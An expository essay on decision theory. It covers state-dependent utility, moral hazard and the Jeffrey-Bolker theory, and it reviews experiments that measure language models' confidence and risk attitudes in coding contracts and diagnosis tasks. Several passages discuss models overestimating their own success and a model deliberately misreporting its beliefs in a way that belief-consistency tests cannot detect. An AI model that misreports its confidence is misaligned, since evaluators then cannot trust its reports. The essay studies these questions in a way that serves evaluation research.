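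When rewards depend on the state, an agent's choices may also not reveal whether it considers an event possible. Someone who is indifferent to all prizes paid after their death may be certain of surviving, or may have no use for money once dead.

### What state-dependence leaves intact

Choices can reveal some forms of state-dependent utility. Drèze suggests replacing the archer's prize of $100 with an even chance of $20 or $200. If the archer finds the $100 and the gamble equally good as prizes for winning, but not as prizes for losing, then winning changes the archer's attitude to risk. This violates the assumption that utility is the same in every state. But if winning multiplies the utility of every prize by the same factor, the observer can't detect the change, because all such comparisons stay the same.

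Changes of this undetectable kind barely affect the reward scale within a state. Baccelli points out that the ranking of utility differences is the same in every state, and so is the usual measure of risk aversion. If B is four fifths of the way from C to A when E happens, it is also four fifths of the way when E doesn't happen. The bets therefore determine most of what decision theorists want to know about utility, but almost nothing about beliefs. They also don't determine whether the distance from C to A is larger in one state than in another.

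In the tradeoff method, all the outcomes in the sequence occur when event E happens, so any factor that applies to prizes in that state cancels along with the probability. If attitudes to risk also vary with the state, the method still recovers the utilities that apply when E happens, but using another event may give a different scale.

### When the agent can change the odds

The archer's temptation to miss the target is an example of what economists call moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where someone who has insured a house for more than it is worth may become careless about fire, or even start one. In decision theory, it covers any case in which the agent's acts can causally influence the events that determine its prizes, rather than only provide evidence about them.

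Moral hazard can defeat the tradeoff method. Let E be the agent's success at a task, and suppose that utility equals the outcome. The reference outcomes for failure are 0 and 1, and the sequence starts at 2. If the probability of success is always 0.5, the agent names the X that satisfies

0.5 × X + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1

which is 3. The full sequence is 2, 3, 4, 5, and its steps are equal, as they should be.

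Now suppose the agent tries harder when failure would leave it with 0. Its effort raises the probability of success to 0.6 in the gamble with reference outcome 0, while the probability stays at 0.5 in the other gamble. The equation becomes

0.6 × X + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1

and the agent names 2.5. The next two answers are 2.92 and 3.26. Each step is five sixths as long as the one before, so the sequence never reaches 5, however many questions the observer asks. The observer, who believes that all the steps are equal in utility, infers that each extra unit is worth more than the last. In fact every unit is worth the same.

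An agent that dislikes effort has a reason to behave this way, because in the first question success adds 2.5 to the outcome in one gamble and only 1 in the other. The calculation above leaves out the cost of effort, which would change the answers again. If the cost is 0.2, the agent needs 0.6X - 0.2 to equal 1.5, so it names 2.83 instead of 2.5.

The tradeoff method fails when the agent's influence on E differs between the gambles it compares, as it can when influencing E takes effort. If the agent instead raised the probability to 0.6 in both gambles, it would name 2.67, 3.33 and 4, and the steps would be equal. An agent that can influence E without effort does this, because it always makes E as likely as possible when E brings the better prize. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) recovers a utility scale for such agents from pairs of gambles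 like those in the tradeoff method.

### How moral hazard shows up in bets

Baccelli's main example is a manager who decides whether one of her employees gets a promotion. Another employee, whom she doesn't know, has a 50 per cent chance of promotion, and she can't affect it. The observer sees her bets but doesn't know that she controls one of the promotions. The bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Both promoted | Only the stranger | Only her employee | Neither |
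|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 |
| 2 | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| 3 | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 |

Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the stranger is not promoted, and so do bets 3 and 4. If the stranger is promoted, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2. By P2, a manager who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

With bet 1, she promotes her employee and has an even chance of $50 or $40. With bet 2, her best option is to refuse the promotion, which gives her an even chance of $50 or $30, so she prefers bet 1. With bet 4, she refuses the promotion and has an even chance of $50 or $100. Bet 3 offers at best either an even chance of $50 or $10 or an even chance of $0 or $100, so she prefers bet 4. Her choices violate P2, although they are sensible given her influence.

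She can also violate P3. She prefers $50 to nothing, but if a bet pays $100 when her employee isn't promoted, she doesn't care whether it pays $50 or nothing when the employee is promoted, because she will refuse the promotion and collect the $100 either way.

If using her influence doesn't lower her utility, she bets on whichever event she can make more likely, whatever the prizes, and P4 holds. Suppose instead that her utility equals the money she receives, minus 20 if she promotes her employee, or proportionally less if she only makes the promotion more likely. A bet of $100 on her employee's promotion is worth 100 - 20 = 80 to her, compared with 50 for the same bet on the stranger. But if the bets pay $50 for a promotion and $40 otherwise, the extra $10 is less than the 20 units she would lose, so she doesn't promote her employee. The bet on her employee is then worth 40 and the bet on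 the stranger 45. Her choice of event depends on the prizes, which violates P4.

The observer can infer from these violations that no single set of probabilities fits, but not why. An agent with free influence evaluates each bet by the most favourable probabilities it can bring about, while an optimist with no influence might use the most favourable probabilities it considers plausible. Baccelli shows that the two make the same bets.

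Drèze proposes a test in which a coin toss decides whether the archer gets $100,000 for winning the contest or for losing it. An archer who can't or won't influence the contest has no reason to care whether the toss comes before or after it, but one who plans to aim according to the prize wants to know the result beforehand. Tax authorities use the same principle when they choose which returns to audit only after people have filed them. The test can't separate influence from optimism, because an optimist may also want an early toss, expecting luck to favour whichever bet the toss selects.

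### Influence that leaves no sign in the bets

Moral hazard doesn't always violate Savage's axioms. In the simplest case, an agent with linear utility values a 25 per cent chance of winning $100 at $25. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount also values a bet on the same prize at $25 if it can raise the chance of winning to 50 per cent, since 0.5 × √100 = √25.

Baccelli (2021) works through a larger example with two acts and three states. The first two rows give the outcomes of the acts, and the other rows give possible probabilities:

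| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of act f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| Outcome of act g | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Fixed probabilities, u(x) = x | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Probabilities under f, u(x) = √x | 12/35 | 17/35 | 6/35 |
| Probabilities under g, u(x) = log₂ x | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With fixed probabilities and linear utility, the acts have expected utilities of

f: 1/5 × 49 + 3/5 × 25 + 1/5 × 1 = 25

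g: 1/5 × 2 + 3/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 32 = 8

The acts' certainty equivalents are therefore 25 and 8.

In the alternative account, the agent affects the odds. Under f, it has square-root utility and the probabilities in the fourth row:

12/35 × 7 + 17/35 × 5 + 6/35 × 1 = 175/35 = 5

Since 5 is the square root of 25, the certainty equivalent is again 25. Under g, the agent has logarithmic utility and the probabilities in the last row:

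0 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3

Since 3 is the base-2 logarithm of 8, the certainty equivalent is again 8.

This account fits an agent that works to improve its chances. Under f, it raises the probability of the best outcome from 20 to 34 per cent and lowers that of the worst from 20 to 17 per cent. Under g, it raises the probability of the best outcome from 20 to 50 per cent. Baccelli suggests that the flatter utility curves represent the disutility of this effort, which exactly offsets the better odds. Many other combinations of utilities and probabilities would fit too. With square-root utility, for instance, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 also give f a certainty equivalent of 25.

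Here the observer can recover neither the reward scale nor the probabilities. The observer cannot tell, for example, whether 8 is a fifth of the way from 2 to 32, as on a linear scale, or halfway, as on a logarithmic scale. Undetectable state-dependent utility never causes this confusion between scales.

The example is somewhat artificial, because the agent's utility for money changes with the act. Its expected utilities of 5 and 3 are on different scales, so it can compare f with g only through their certainty equivalents. But influence can also remain hidden when the agent has a single utility function and subtracts the disutility of effort from it.

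Suppose the agent's utility equals the outcome x, and changing the probabilities of the states from p to q costs it KL(q, p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms. This is the problem of a language model trained with a penalty for leaving its reference policy, with states in place of answers. The solution given earlier for that problem implies that the agent's best result from a gamble is

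log₂(p(s₁) × 2^x₁ + p(s₂) × 2^x₂ + ...)

where x₁ is the outcome in state s₁, and so on. The agent therefore ranks gambles by the average of 2^x under the original probabilities. It satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and an observer who assumes fixed odds will conclude that its utility is 2^x.

If E initially has a probability of one half, this agent answers the tradeoff questions from the earlier example with 2.32, 2.58, 2.81 and 3. The observer places 2.58 halfway between 2 and 3 on the reward scale, but it is actually 0.58 of the way from 2 to 3. Repeating the questions with other reference outcomes, or with another event that the agent can influence just as easily, gives the same wrong scale.

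Drèze's timing test does reveal the influence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 3 if E happens and 0 otherwise, or 0 if E happens and 3 otherwise. If the coin is tossed before the agent acts, the agent can direct its effort toward the outcome that pays 3, and the prospect is worth log₂((8 + 1)/2), or about 2.17. If the coin is tossed after the event, effort can't help, and the prospect is worth 1.5. An agent that really had a utility of 2^x and no influence would not care about the timing.

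### Whether influence can reveal beliefs

Moral hazard makes beliefs harder to measure in one way, but Drèze and the economist Edi Karni have both argued that it can also solve the problem of state-dependent utility. Suppose the archer can choose any chance of winning between 20 and 80 per cent, without effort or expense. The archer chooses 80 per cent when the prize is for winning and 20 per cent when it is for losing.

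An observer who suspects state-dependent utility can try to rescale these probabilities, multiplying the chance of winning by a and the chance of losing by b, and adjusting the utilities to match. The new chances still have to add up to one in both cases:

0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.2a + 0.8b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no other probabilities fit. If the chance of winning were fixed at 50 per cent, there would be only one equation, 0.5a + 0.5b = 1. It has many solutions, including a = 2/3 and b = 4/3, which turned one half into one third in the earlier example.

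With more states, the observer needs more equations. Baccelli proves that the probabilities are unique if the agent uses at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Sets are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The proof assumes that effort is free and that the utility of a prize in a given state doesn't also depend on the act.

An observer may not be able to identify the probabilities of the states even when the person choosing can influence every state. Suppose a manager can choose how risky a project is, and a riskier project raises the chances of a large profit and a large loss equally. The probabilities of a large loss, a middling result and a large profit are then p, 1 - 2p and p. Halving the first and multiplying the last by 1.5 gives p/2, 1 - 2p and 3p/2, which still add up to 1 for every p. The manager can affect all three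 states, but the observer can't tell which set of probabilities is right. Baccelli uses a case of this form to correct an earlier claim by Drèze and Aldo Rustichini that influence over every state is enough.

In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, an early version of a theory published in 2011, Karni (2008) lets the observer see both the agent's actions and its bets. In one example, a person gets a cholesterol test, chooses a diet and exercise plan, and buys insurance, which is a bet on their future health. The plan affects the person both by changing their chance of a heart attack and by being unpleasant to follow.

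In Karni's method, the observer looks for insurance that makes a heart attack and good health equally good overall. A person with this insurance has no reason to diet to avoid a heart attack, so the test result should not affect how strongly they prefer one plan to another. The observer can use this pattern in choices to identify a bet with constant utility, instead of assuming that a fixed sum of money has constant utility. From such bets, Karni derives the probability of each health outcome for each plan and test result, and a separate disutility for each plan.

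The theory requires enough bets of this kind, and Karni acknowledges that there may be none. For example, perhaps no payment could compensate for a severe illness. The actions must also change the probabilities enough to rule out every rescaling, and in the case of the risky project they would not.

Baccelli's reply concerns agents whose effort is hidden and costly. Such an agent may believe it can influence events and yet bet exactly like an agent that can't, because the cost offsets the better odds. Its bets then satisfy Savage's axioms, and many probabilities again fit them. The agent with the Kullback-Leibler cost is an example. Baccelli notes that both Drèze and Karni knew unequal costs could prevent identification. Drèze explicitly excludes efforts the agent likes or dislikes in themselves, and the case of an archer whose aim gets worse when the stakes are high. The objection has less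 force against Karni's theory, which includes costs but requires the observer to see the actions.

Baccelli also doubts that the recovered numbers are the ones the observer wanted. For the archer, these numbers are a 20 per cent chance of winning when trying to lose and an 80 per cent chance when trying to win. An observer who wants to know how likely the archer is to win when there is no bet needs a different number, and the theory provides no way to obtain it.

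### What an experimenter can do

An experimenter who controls the questions can avoid some of these problems. The most useful precaution is to base the gambles on a random device that the agent can't affect, such as a die that someone else rolls. Davidson and colleagues' dice with nonsense syllables also reduced the risk that people would care about the result itself. Each remedy depends on its own assumptions:

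| Remedy | What it achieves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a random device, or draw the result beforehand and seal it | Removes the agent's influence on the event | The agent believes it has no influence and doesn't care about the result itself |
| Repeat the tradeoff questions with such a device | Reveals distortions caused by influence on the original event | Prizes have the same relative values under both events |
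| Compare coin tosses before and after the event | Detects influence, including some that Savage's axioms miss | The agent has no other reason to want an early toss, such as curiosity or optimism |
| Keep the prizes small | Weakens the incentive to change the odds | The probability at small stakes is the one of interest |
| Observe the agent's actions, as in Karni's theory | Separates probabilities under different actions and measures the cost of each action | All relevant effort is visible, and bets with constant utility exist |
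| Ask about hypothetical lotteries over states and prizes | Compares the utility of a prize across states | The agent can answer as if the stated odds were true |

The experimenter can use the device to measure the utilities of money and other prizes, then use those utilities to estimate the probability of another event. But a bet on that event brings back the incentive to influence it. The archer with free influence would appear to assign a probability of 0.8 to winning when betting on winning, and 0.8 to losing when betting on losing. Offering both bets is an easy way to detect the problem, since the two probabilities should add up to 1 rather than 1.6. However, state-dependent utility or optimism could also push the total above 1, so the check can't show which explanation is correct.

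Small prizes help measure only the probability, not how much the agent values large outcomes. An archer who ignores $100 may still care a great deal about winning the contest. A random device, such as a die, avoids that difficulty in measuring the utility of money, but it can't replace the event in measuring how likely an agent thinks it is to succeed.

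## Language models betting on their own success

An observer can also ask an agent how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models coding jobs, asked them to estimate their chance of success before starting, and let them accept or decline. The odds depend on a program the model hasn't written yet, so the experimenter can't state them in the question.

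### Nine contracts

Each contract was a Python task from BigCodeBench, a public set of 1,140 programming problems. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining left the total unchanged. In a single reply, the model gave its chance of success as a percentage, then answered yes or no to the contract. If it accepted, it had one attempt, without hidden reasoning, and then received the result and its running total. All of this stayed in the model's context for the next contract.

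Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model tested at the time could solve and 193 that none could. Each series had nine contracts, each either solvable or not, and each model worked through all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

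Every model overestimated its chances, even at the ninth contract, after repeated failures. Experience changed some models' decisions much more than their estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, which raised its profits, although it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even.

A small drop in confidence can cause a large drop in acceptance if many estimates lie just above the threshold. Suppose a model accepts a contract when it estimates at least a 70 per cent chance of success, and its estimates for three contracts are 72, 74 and 90 per cent. If experience lowers each estimate by 5 points, the model accepts one contract instead of three. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it would still accept all three.

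Newer models are also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder programming tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate how likely each finished solution was to succeed. The average estimate was 73 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, against an actual success rate of 35 per cent; 77 against 22 for Gemini 3 Pro; and 61 against 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models also overestimate their success before starting command-line tasks. On one benchmark, the estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

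### From a threshold to a utility function

Suppose a model has a total of w dollars, and p is the estimate at which it switches from declining to accepting. At that point it is indifferent, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 - p) × u(w - 1) = u(w)

Solving for p gives

p = (u(w) - u(w - 1)) / (u(w + 1) - u(w - 1))

This is the standard gamble again. The threshold shows how far the utility of the current total lies along the way from one dollar less to one dollar more. The equation also relates each step in utility to the one below it:

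u(w + 1) - u(w) = ((1 - p) / p) × (u(w) - u(w - 1))

If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, the threshold at a total of $1 gives u(2), the threshold at $2 gives u(3), and so on. The thresholds at zero and below give the utilities of losses. If the threshold is 0.7 at every total, each dollar is worth 3/7 as much as the one before, so u(2) is 1.43, u(3) is 1.61, u(-1) is -2.33, and u(-2) is -7.78.

Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by running total and found the threshold in each group that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The resulting utility functions rose with money and showed risk aversion at every total for every model. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant from -$2 upward and lower for larger losses. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally given their stated estimates,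 and did badly because the estimates were too high.

Only the thresholds could have contradicted the theory, because any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 makes (1 - p)/p positive, and the formula then produces a utility function that rises with money. If a model accepts 95 per cent of its contracts, even a good fit to a threshold is weak evidence for the theory, since a rule of accepting every contract would correctly predict 95 per cent of the model's decisions.

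A high threshold could also have other explanations. The instructions told the models to maximize profit, which implies a threshold of 0.5, but also to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing. A model that followed the second instruction would look risk-averse regardless of how it valued money. Past failures could also raise the threshold, since a model at -$3 has failed at least three times and the instructions said that such failures were a sign of overconfidence.

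The formula also leaves out the disutility of writing the program. If that disutility equals c dollars and every dollar is worth the same to the model, the model is indifferent when 2p - 1 = c. A threshold of 0.7 then implies a disutility of 40 cents and no risk aversion.

### One threshold, two probabilities

Suppose a model accepts contracts when it states a chance of success of 70 per cent or more, but succeeds on only half of those it rates at exactly 70 per cent. An observer who uses the actual success rate puts p = 0.5 into the formula and finds that all the steps in utility are equal, so the model appears risk-neutral. A second observer uses the stated estimate, p = 0.7, and concludes that each dollar is worth less than half as much to the model as the one before.

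The relevant success rate is the one for contracts at the threshold. The experiment fixed the overall rate at 50 per cent, but a model with some ability to tell the tasks apart would succeed more often on the contracts it considered promising.

The observers also disagree about choices that involve no programming. If someone offers the model a gamble with a stated 60 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $1, the first observer expects it to accept, because the average gain is 20 cents. The second expects it to refuse, because 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 2.33 is negative. If the model believes the stated odds, adding a few such gambles at each total would help show which utility function is right.

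Without them, the answer depends on the probability the model actually assigns to its own success. The second observer is right if that probability is 0.7, and the first is right if it is 0.5 and the model inflates its reports. If it is 0.6, both are wrong, and each dollar is worth two thirds of the one before.

A model's stated estimate of its chance of success depends on when it is asked, so it is unclear which estimate to use. Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, and it fell at least as much on successful attempts as on failed ones.

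### Testing a stated probability against decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether a model could be acting on the probability it states, without assuming a particular utility function. In its medical diagnosis tasks, the model gives the probability that a patient has a condition in one conversation. In another, it sees the same evidence and decides whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

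They assume that utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. Without this assumption, any behaviour would pass, since the model's utility could be highest for whatever action it took with each patient. Choices may be noisy, as long as the model trades off expected utility against a convex penalty on its choice probabilities. This covers logistic choice noise and the penalty for leaving a reference policy.

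An agent of this kind must pass two tests if it holds the beliefs it reports. One is that, given its stated probability, its action should provide no further information about the patient's true condition. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, of whom 18 have it, and not in the other 60, of whom 12 have it. The stated probability matches the overall rate, but the rate is 45 per cent among the patients it diagnosed and 20 per cent among the rest, so the model used information that its report left out.

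The other test is whether choices shift, as the stated probability rises, towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues can test this without knowing what the actions are worth. They divide the cases into five groups by stated probability and search for any set of values that would make the shifts consistent.

They applied both tests to GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases from each of four medical settings:

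| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from knowing the action | Settings with a clear shift in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 |

A statistical test found that the action carried some extra information about the patient in all 16 combinations of model and setting, but in four of them, knowing the action didn't improve predictions. Only Llama on children's fevers clearly failed the second test. So for the stronger models, the stated probability contains most of the information behind the decision.

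In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the decision came straight after the stated number, so the number could easily have influenced it. Asking for the two in separate conversations prevents this, but the model may form a different belief each time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and found that about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. If the model reads the evidence differently in the second conversation, its decision will contain information that the stated number doesn't, even when both are honest.

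Passing the tests would not settle the disagreement between the two observers. A model that always reported the square root of its own probability, turning 0.5 into 0.71, could pass both tests, because the report contains all the information in the probability and rises whenever it rises. An observer who trusted those reports would still find risk aversion in a model that has none. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't exclude deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. Passing them shows only that some rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same choices.

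### Changing the stakes

Barkan and colleagues always offered a gain and a loss of $1, so a model with a fixed habit of accepting from 70 per cent upward would make the same choices as one that weighs the stakes. Changing the payoffs can separate the two. With the utilities calculated above for a threshold of 0.7, a model that weighs the stakes and has a total of zero should accept a contract that pays $2 and costs $1 from 62 per cent upward, while a model with the fixed habit would still accept only from 70 per cent.

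Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stakes for models answering exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model that values every point equally should answer only if its probability of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

The break-even confidence for answering is 50 per cent when the penalty λ is 1, 91 per cent when it is 10 and 99 per cent when it is 100. As the penalty rose, the ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, between 12 and 62 per cent of their decisions matched the best choice given their own stated confidence.

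A utility function fitted to these choices would be strange. A model that answers with a stated confidence of 70 per cent, when a correct answer gains 1 point and an error loses 100, accepts an average loss of 29.3 points. That choice is rational only if losing 100 points is at most 2.33 times as bad as gaining 1 point is good. A simpler explanation is that the model answers questions out of habit and gives the penalty little weight. These results weaken the case for reading the contract thresholds as utilities, though the instructions in the contract experiment urged the models much more strongly to decline.

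Smolin and Wilder found a closer match in newer models. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5.6, on whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment produced the higher average. Each decision came in three equivalent forms. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was at least a third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1.

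For the strongest models, a single number inferred from some answers predicted the others well, and the model's stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of that predictive performance. Their decisions also switched near the instructed thresholds, which is evidence against the kind of distortion that Yamin and colleagues' tests would miss. For example, if a model's stated probability were the square root of the probability it acted on, a model told to act at 20 per cent would switch when its stated probability reached about 45 per cent.

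Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. If a model acts at 33 per cent when told to, but accepts a two-to-one bet only from 45 per cent, gaining 2 points seems to be worth only 0.55/0.45, or 1.2 times, as much as losing 1. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain such a difference. But because they asked whether the model would recommend the bet, the answer may reflect what it considers good advice rather than how much it values points. None of the bets concerned the model's own success.

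### Confidence and the readiness to commit

Experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence in its answer is only part of what drives its decision to answer or abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with the output probability of the chosen answer, adjusted to match actual accuracy. In four models, each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known, so neither captures all of the model's confidence. The researchers also found that internal confidence affects the decision, since shifting the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence moved its abstention rate from 66.5 per cent at one extreme to 7 per cent at the other.

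GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its adjusted confidence was about 77 per cent. If abstaining is worth 0 and a correct answer is worth 1, an error would be worth about −3.3. But Kumaran and colleagues had specified no penalty for errors and had told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. When they instead told it how confident it had to be to answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its measured confidence was 80 per cent and the required level was only 46 per cent. The model may have acted on a lower probability than the measured one, or it may have been more reluctant to make errors than the instruction called for.

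A model's stated confidence may also reflect its decision about whether to give an answer. In a follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before being told that they would choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, and reasoning models showed the same pattern.

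Some of this difference would arise even if confidence measured only the chance of being right, because confidence easily predicts the choices of a model that decides by a confidence threshold. For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the output probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, but predicted correctness no better than chance. This doesn't prove that the remainder is unrelated to truth, because the output probabilities measure the evidence imperfectly. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as expressing a readiness to stand behind an answer.

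If that also holds for contracts, the threshold method becomes circular. Suppose two models are offered the same contract, and each model's own probability of success is 0.6. The cautious model is inclined to decline and reports 50 per cent, while the bold one is inclined to accept and reports 80 per cent. Both accept only when they report at least 70 per cent, so an observer who relies on the reports will assign them the same utility function, even though they differ in the attitude to risk that the function should measure.

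## Jeffrey's theory, in which acts have probabilities

Savage's theory separates acts from events, so an agent has a probability for rain but none for its own choices. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, an agent has preferences and probabilities for propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, such as "I accept the contract" or "it will rain tomorrow." The agent never has to consider gambles it thinks impossible, but its preferences determine the reward scale less tightly than preferences among lotteries do.

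### The averaging formula

Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains desirability as news value, meaning how happy or disappointed the agent would be to learn that the proposition is true.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a refreshing swim with friends, in which the swimmer may get cramp. If the chance of cramp, given the swim, is 10 per cent, and a swim has a desirability of -10 with cramp and 4 without it, then the desirability of the swim is 0.1 × (-10) + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6.

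In general, if X and Y cannot both be true, then

d(X or Y) = (P(X)d(X) + P(Y)d(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

where d is desirability and P is the agent's own probability. Dividing by P(X) + P(Y) turns the weights into probabilities given that X or Y is true. The desirability of "I do this" is therefore the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if the agent does it.

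The value of a swim with cramp is also an average, since the swimmer may or may not drown. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the theory's axioms, assumed that every proposition can be divided further in this way, so the value of every outcome depends on the agent's probabilities.

"X or Y" means only that one of the two is true, not that the agent can choose between them, and each keeps the probability that the agent already gives it. In a lottery, by contrast, someone else assigns a probability to each prize. In Savage's theory, the agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states. Broome gives the example of fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin can affect the weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds the example of controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory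 was that it avoids such gambles.

### What the preferences determine

Two of Bolker's axioms are the most important. Under the averaging axiom, the agent ranks "X or Y" between X and Y, or level with both if it is indifferent between them. This axiom is much weaker than independence, because it covers only combinations weighted by the agent's actual probabilities.

The impartiality axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose X and Y both have a desirability of 0, Z has a desirability of 1, and no two of them can be true together. "X or Z" then has a desirability of P(Z) / (P(X) + P(Z)), and "Y or Z" has a desirability of P(Z) / (P(Y) + P(Z)). The agent is indifferent between these combinations only if X and Y are equally likely, so indifference can be used as a test of equal probability. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer for any Z that is better or worse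 than X and Y. The test works only when the agent values X and Y equally. If X were better than Y, the agent might prefer "X or Z" even if X and Y were equally likely.

This limitation leaves room for other scales. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates a theorem on how much room there is. If P and d represent an agent's preferences, then P' and d' represent the same preferences if and only if

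d'(X) = (a·d(X) + b) / (c·d(X) + e)

P'(X) = P(X) × (c·d(X) + e)

for some constants a, b, c and e that meet three conditions:

- ae - bc is above zero, which keeps better propositions above worse ones.
- c·d(X) + e is above zero for every proposition X that the agent considers possible, which keeps the probabilities positive.
- c·d(T) + e equals 1, where T is a proposition that is true whatever happens, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

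Mathematicians call this change of scale a fractional linear transformation. If c is 0, the last condition makes e equal to 1, so the probabilities stay the same and d' = ad + b, the usual positive affine transformation. If c is not 0, the transformation stretches one end of the scale and compresses the other, and the probabilities change to compensate.

To see why the ranking survives, multiply the two formulas together, which gives P'(X)d'(X) = P(X) × (a·d(X) + b). Putting this into the averaging formula for P' and d' yields

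d'(X or Y) = (a·d(X or Y) + b) / (c·d(X or Y) + e)

The desirability of a combination of propositions therefore changes by the same formula as the desirabilities of its parts. The formula preserves the order of desirabilities, so the ranking of propositions stays the same.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur: good, neutral or bad. Their desirabilities are 1, 0 and -0.5, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Each outcome can be divided further, for instance by tomorrow's weather, but the agent doesn't care about these details.

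Now let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and e = 1. The factor c·d + e is 1.5 for good, 1 for neutral and 0.75 for bad. All three are positive, ae - bc is 1, and T has a desirability of 0.2 × 1 - 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, so the conditions hold. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors and dividing the desirabilities by them gives the new figures:

| Proposition | Original desirability | Original probability | New desirability | New probability |
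|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Good or neutral | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Good or bad | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Good, neutral or bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral or bad | -0.25 | 0.8 | -0.29 | 0.7 |
| Bad | -0.5 | 0.4 | -0.67 | 0.3 |

Every combination keeps its place in the ranking, including the three-way tie at 0. But the gap between good and neutral was twice the gap between neutral and bad, and now the two gaps are equal. Bad was also twice as likely as good, and now they are equally likely.

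The agent's indifference between neutral and "good or bad" explains how both scales can fit, because it is a standard gamble whose odds the observer doesn't know. With the original probabilities, the chance of good, given that the outcome is good or bad, is 0.2/0.6, so neutral lies a third of the way from bad to good. With the new probabilities, that chance is 0.3/0.6, so neutral lies halfway.

With a, b and e unchanged, any c between -1 and 2 also fits, and the ratio of the upper gap to the lower one is (2 - c)/(1 + c). The ratio is 5:1 when c is -0.5 and 1:2 when c is 1, and it can be any positive number. If the agent considers nothing better than good or worse than bad, its preferences show that neutral lies between good and bad, but not where.

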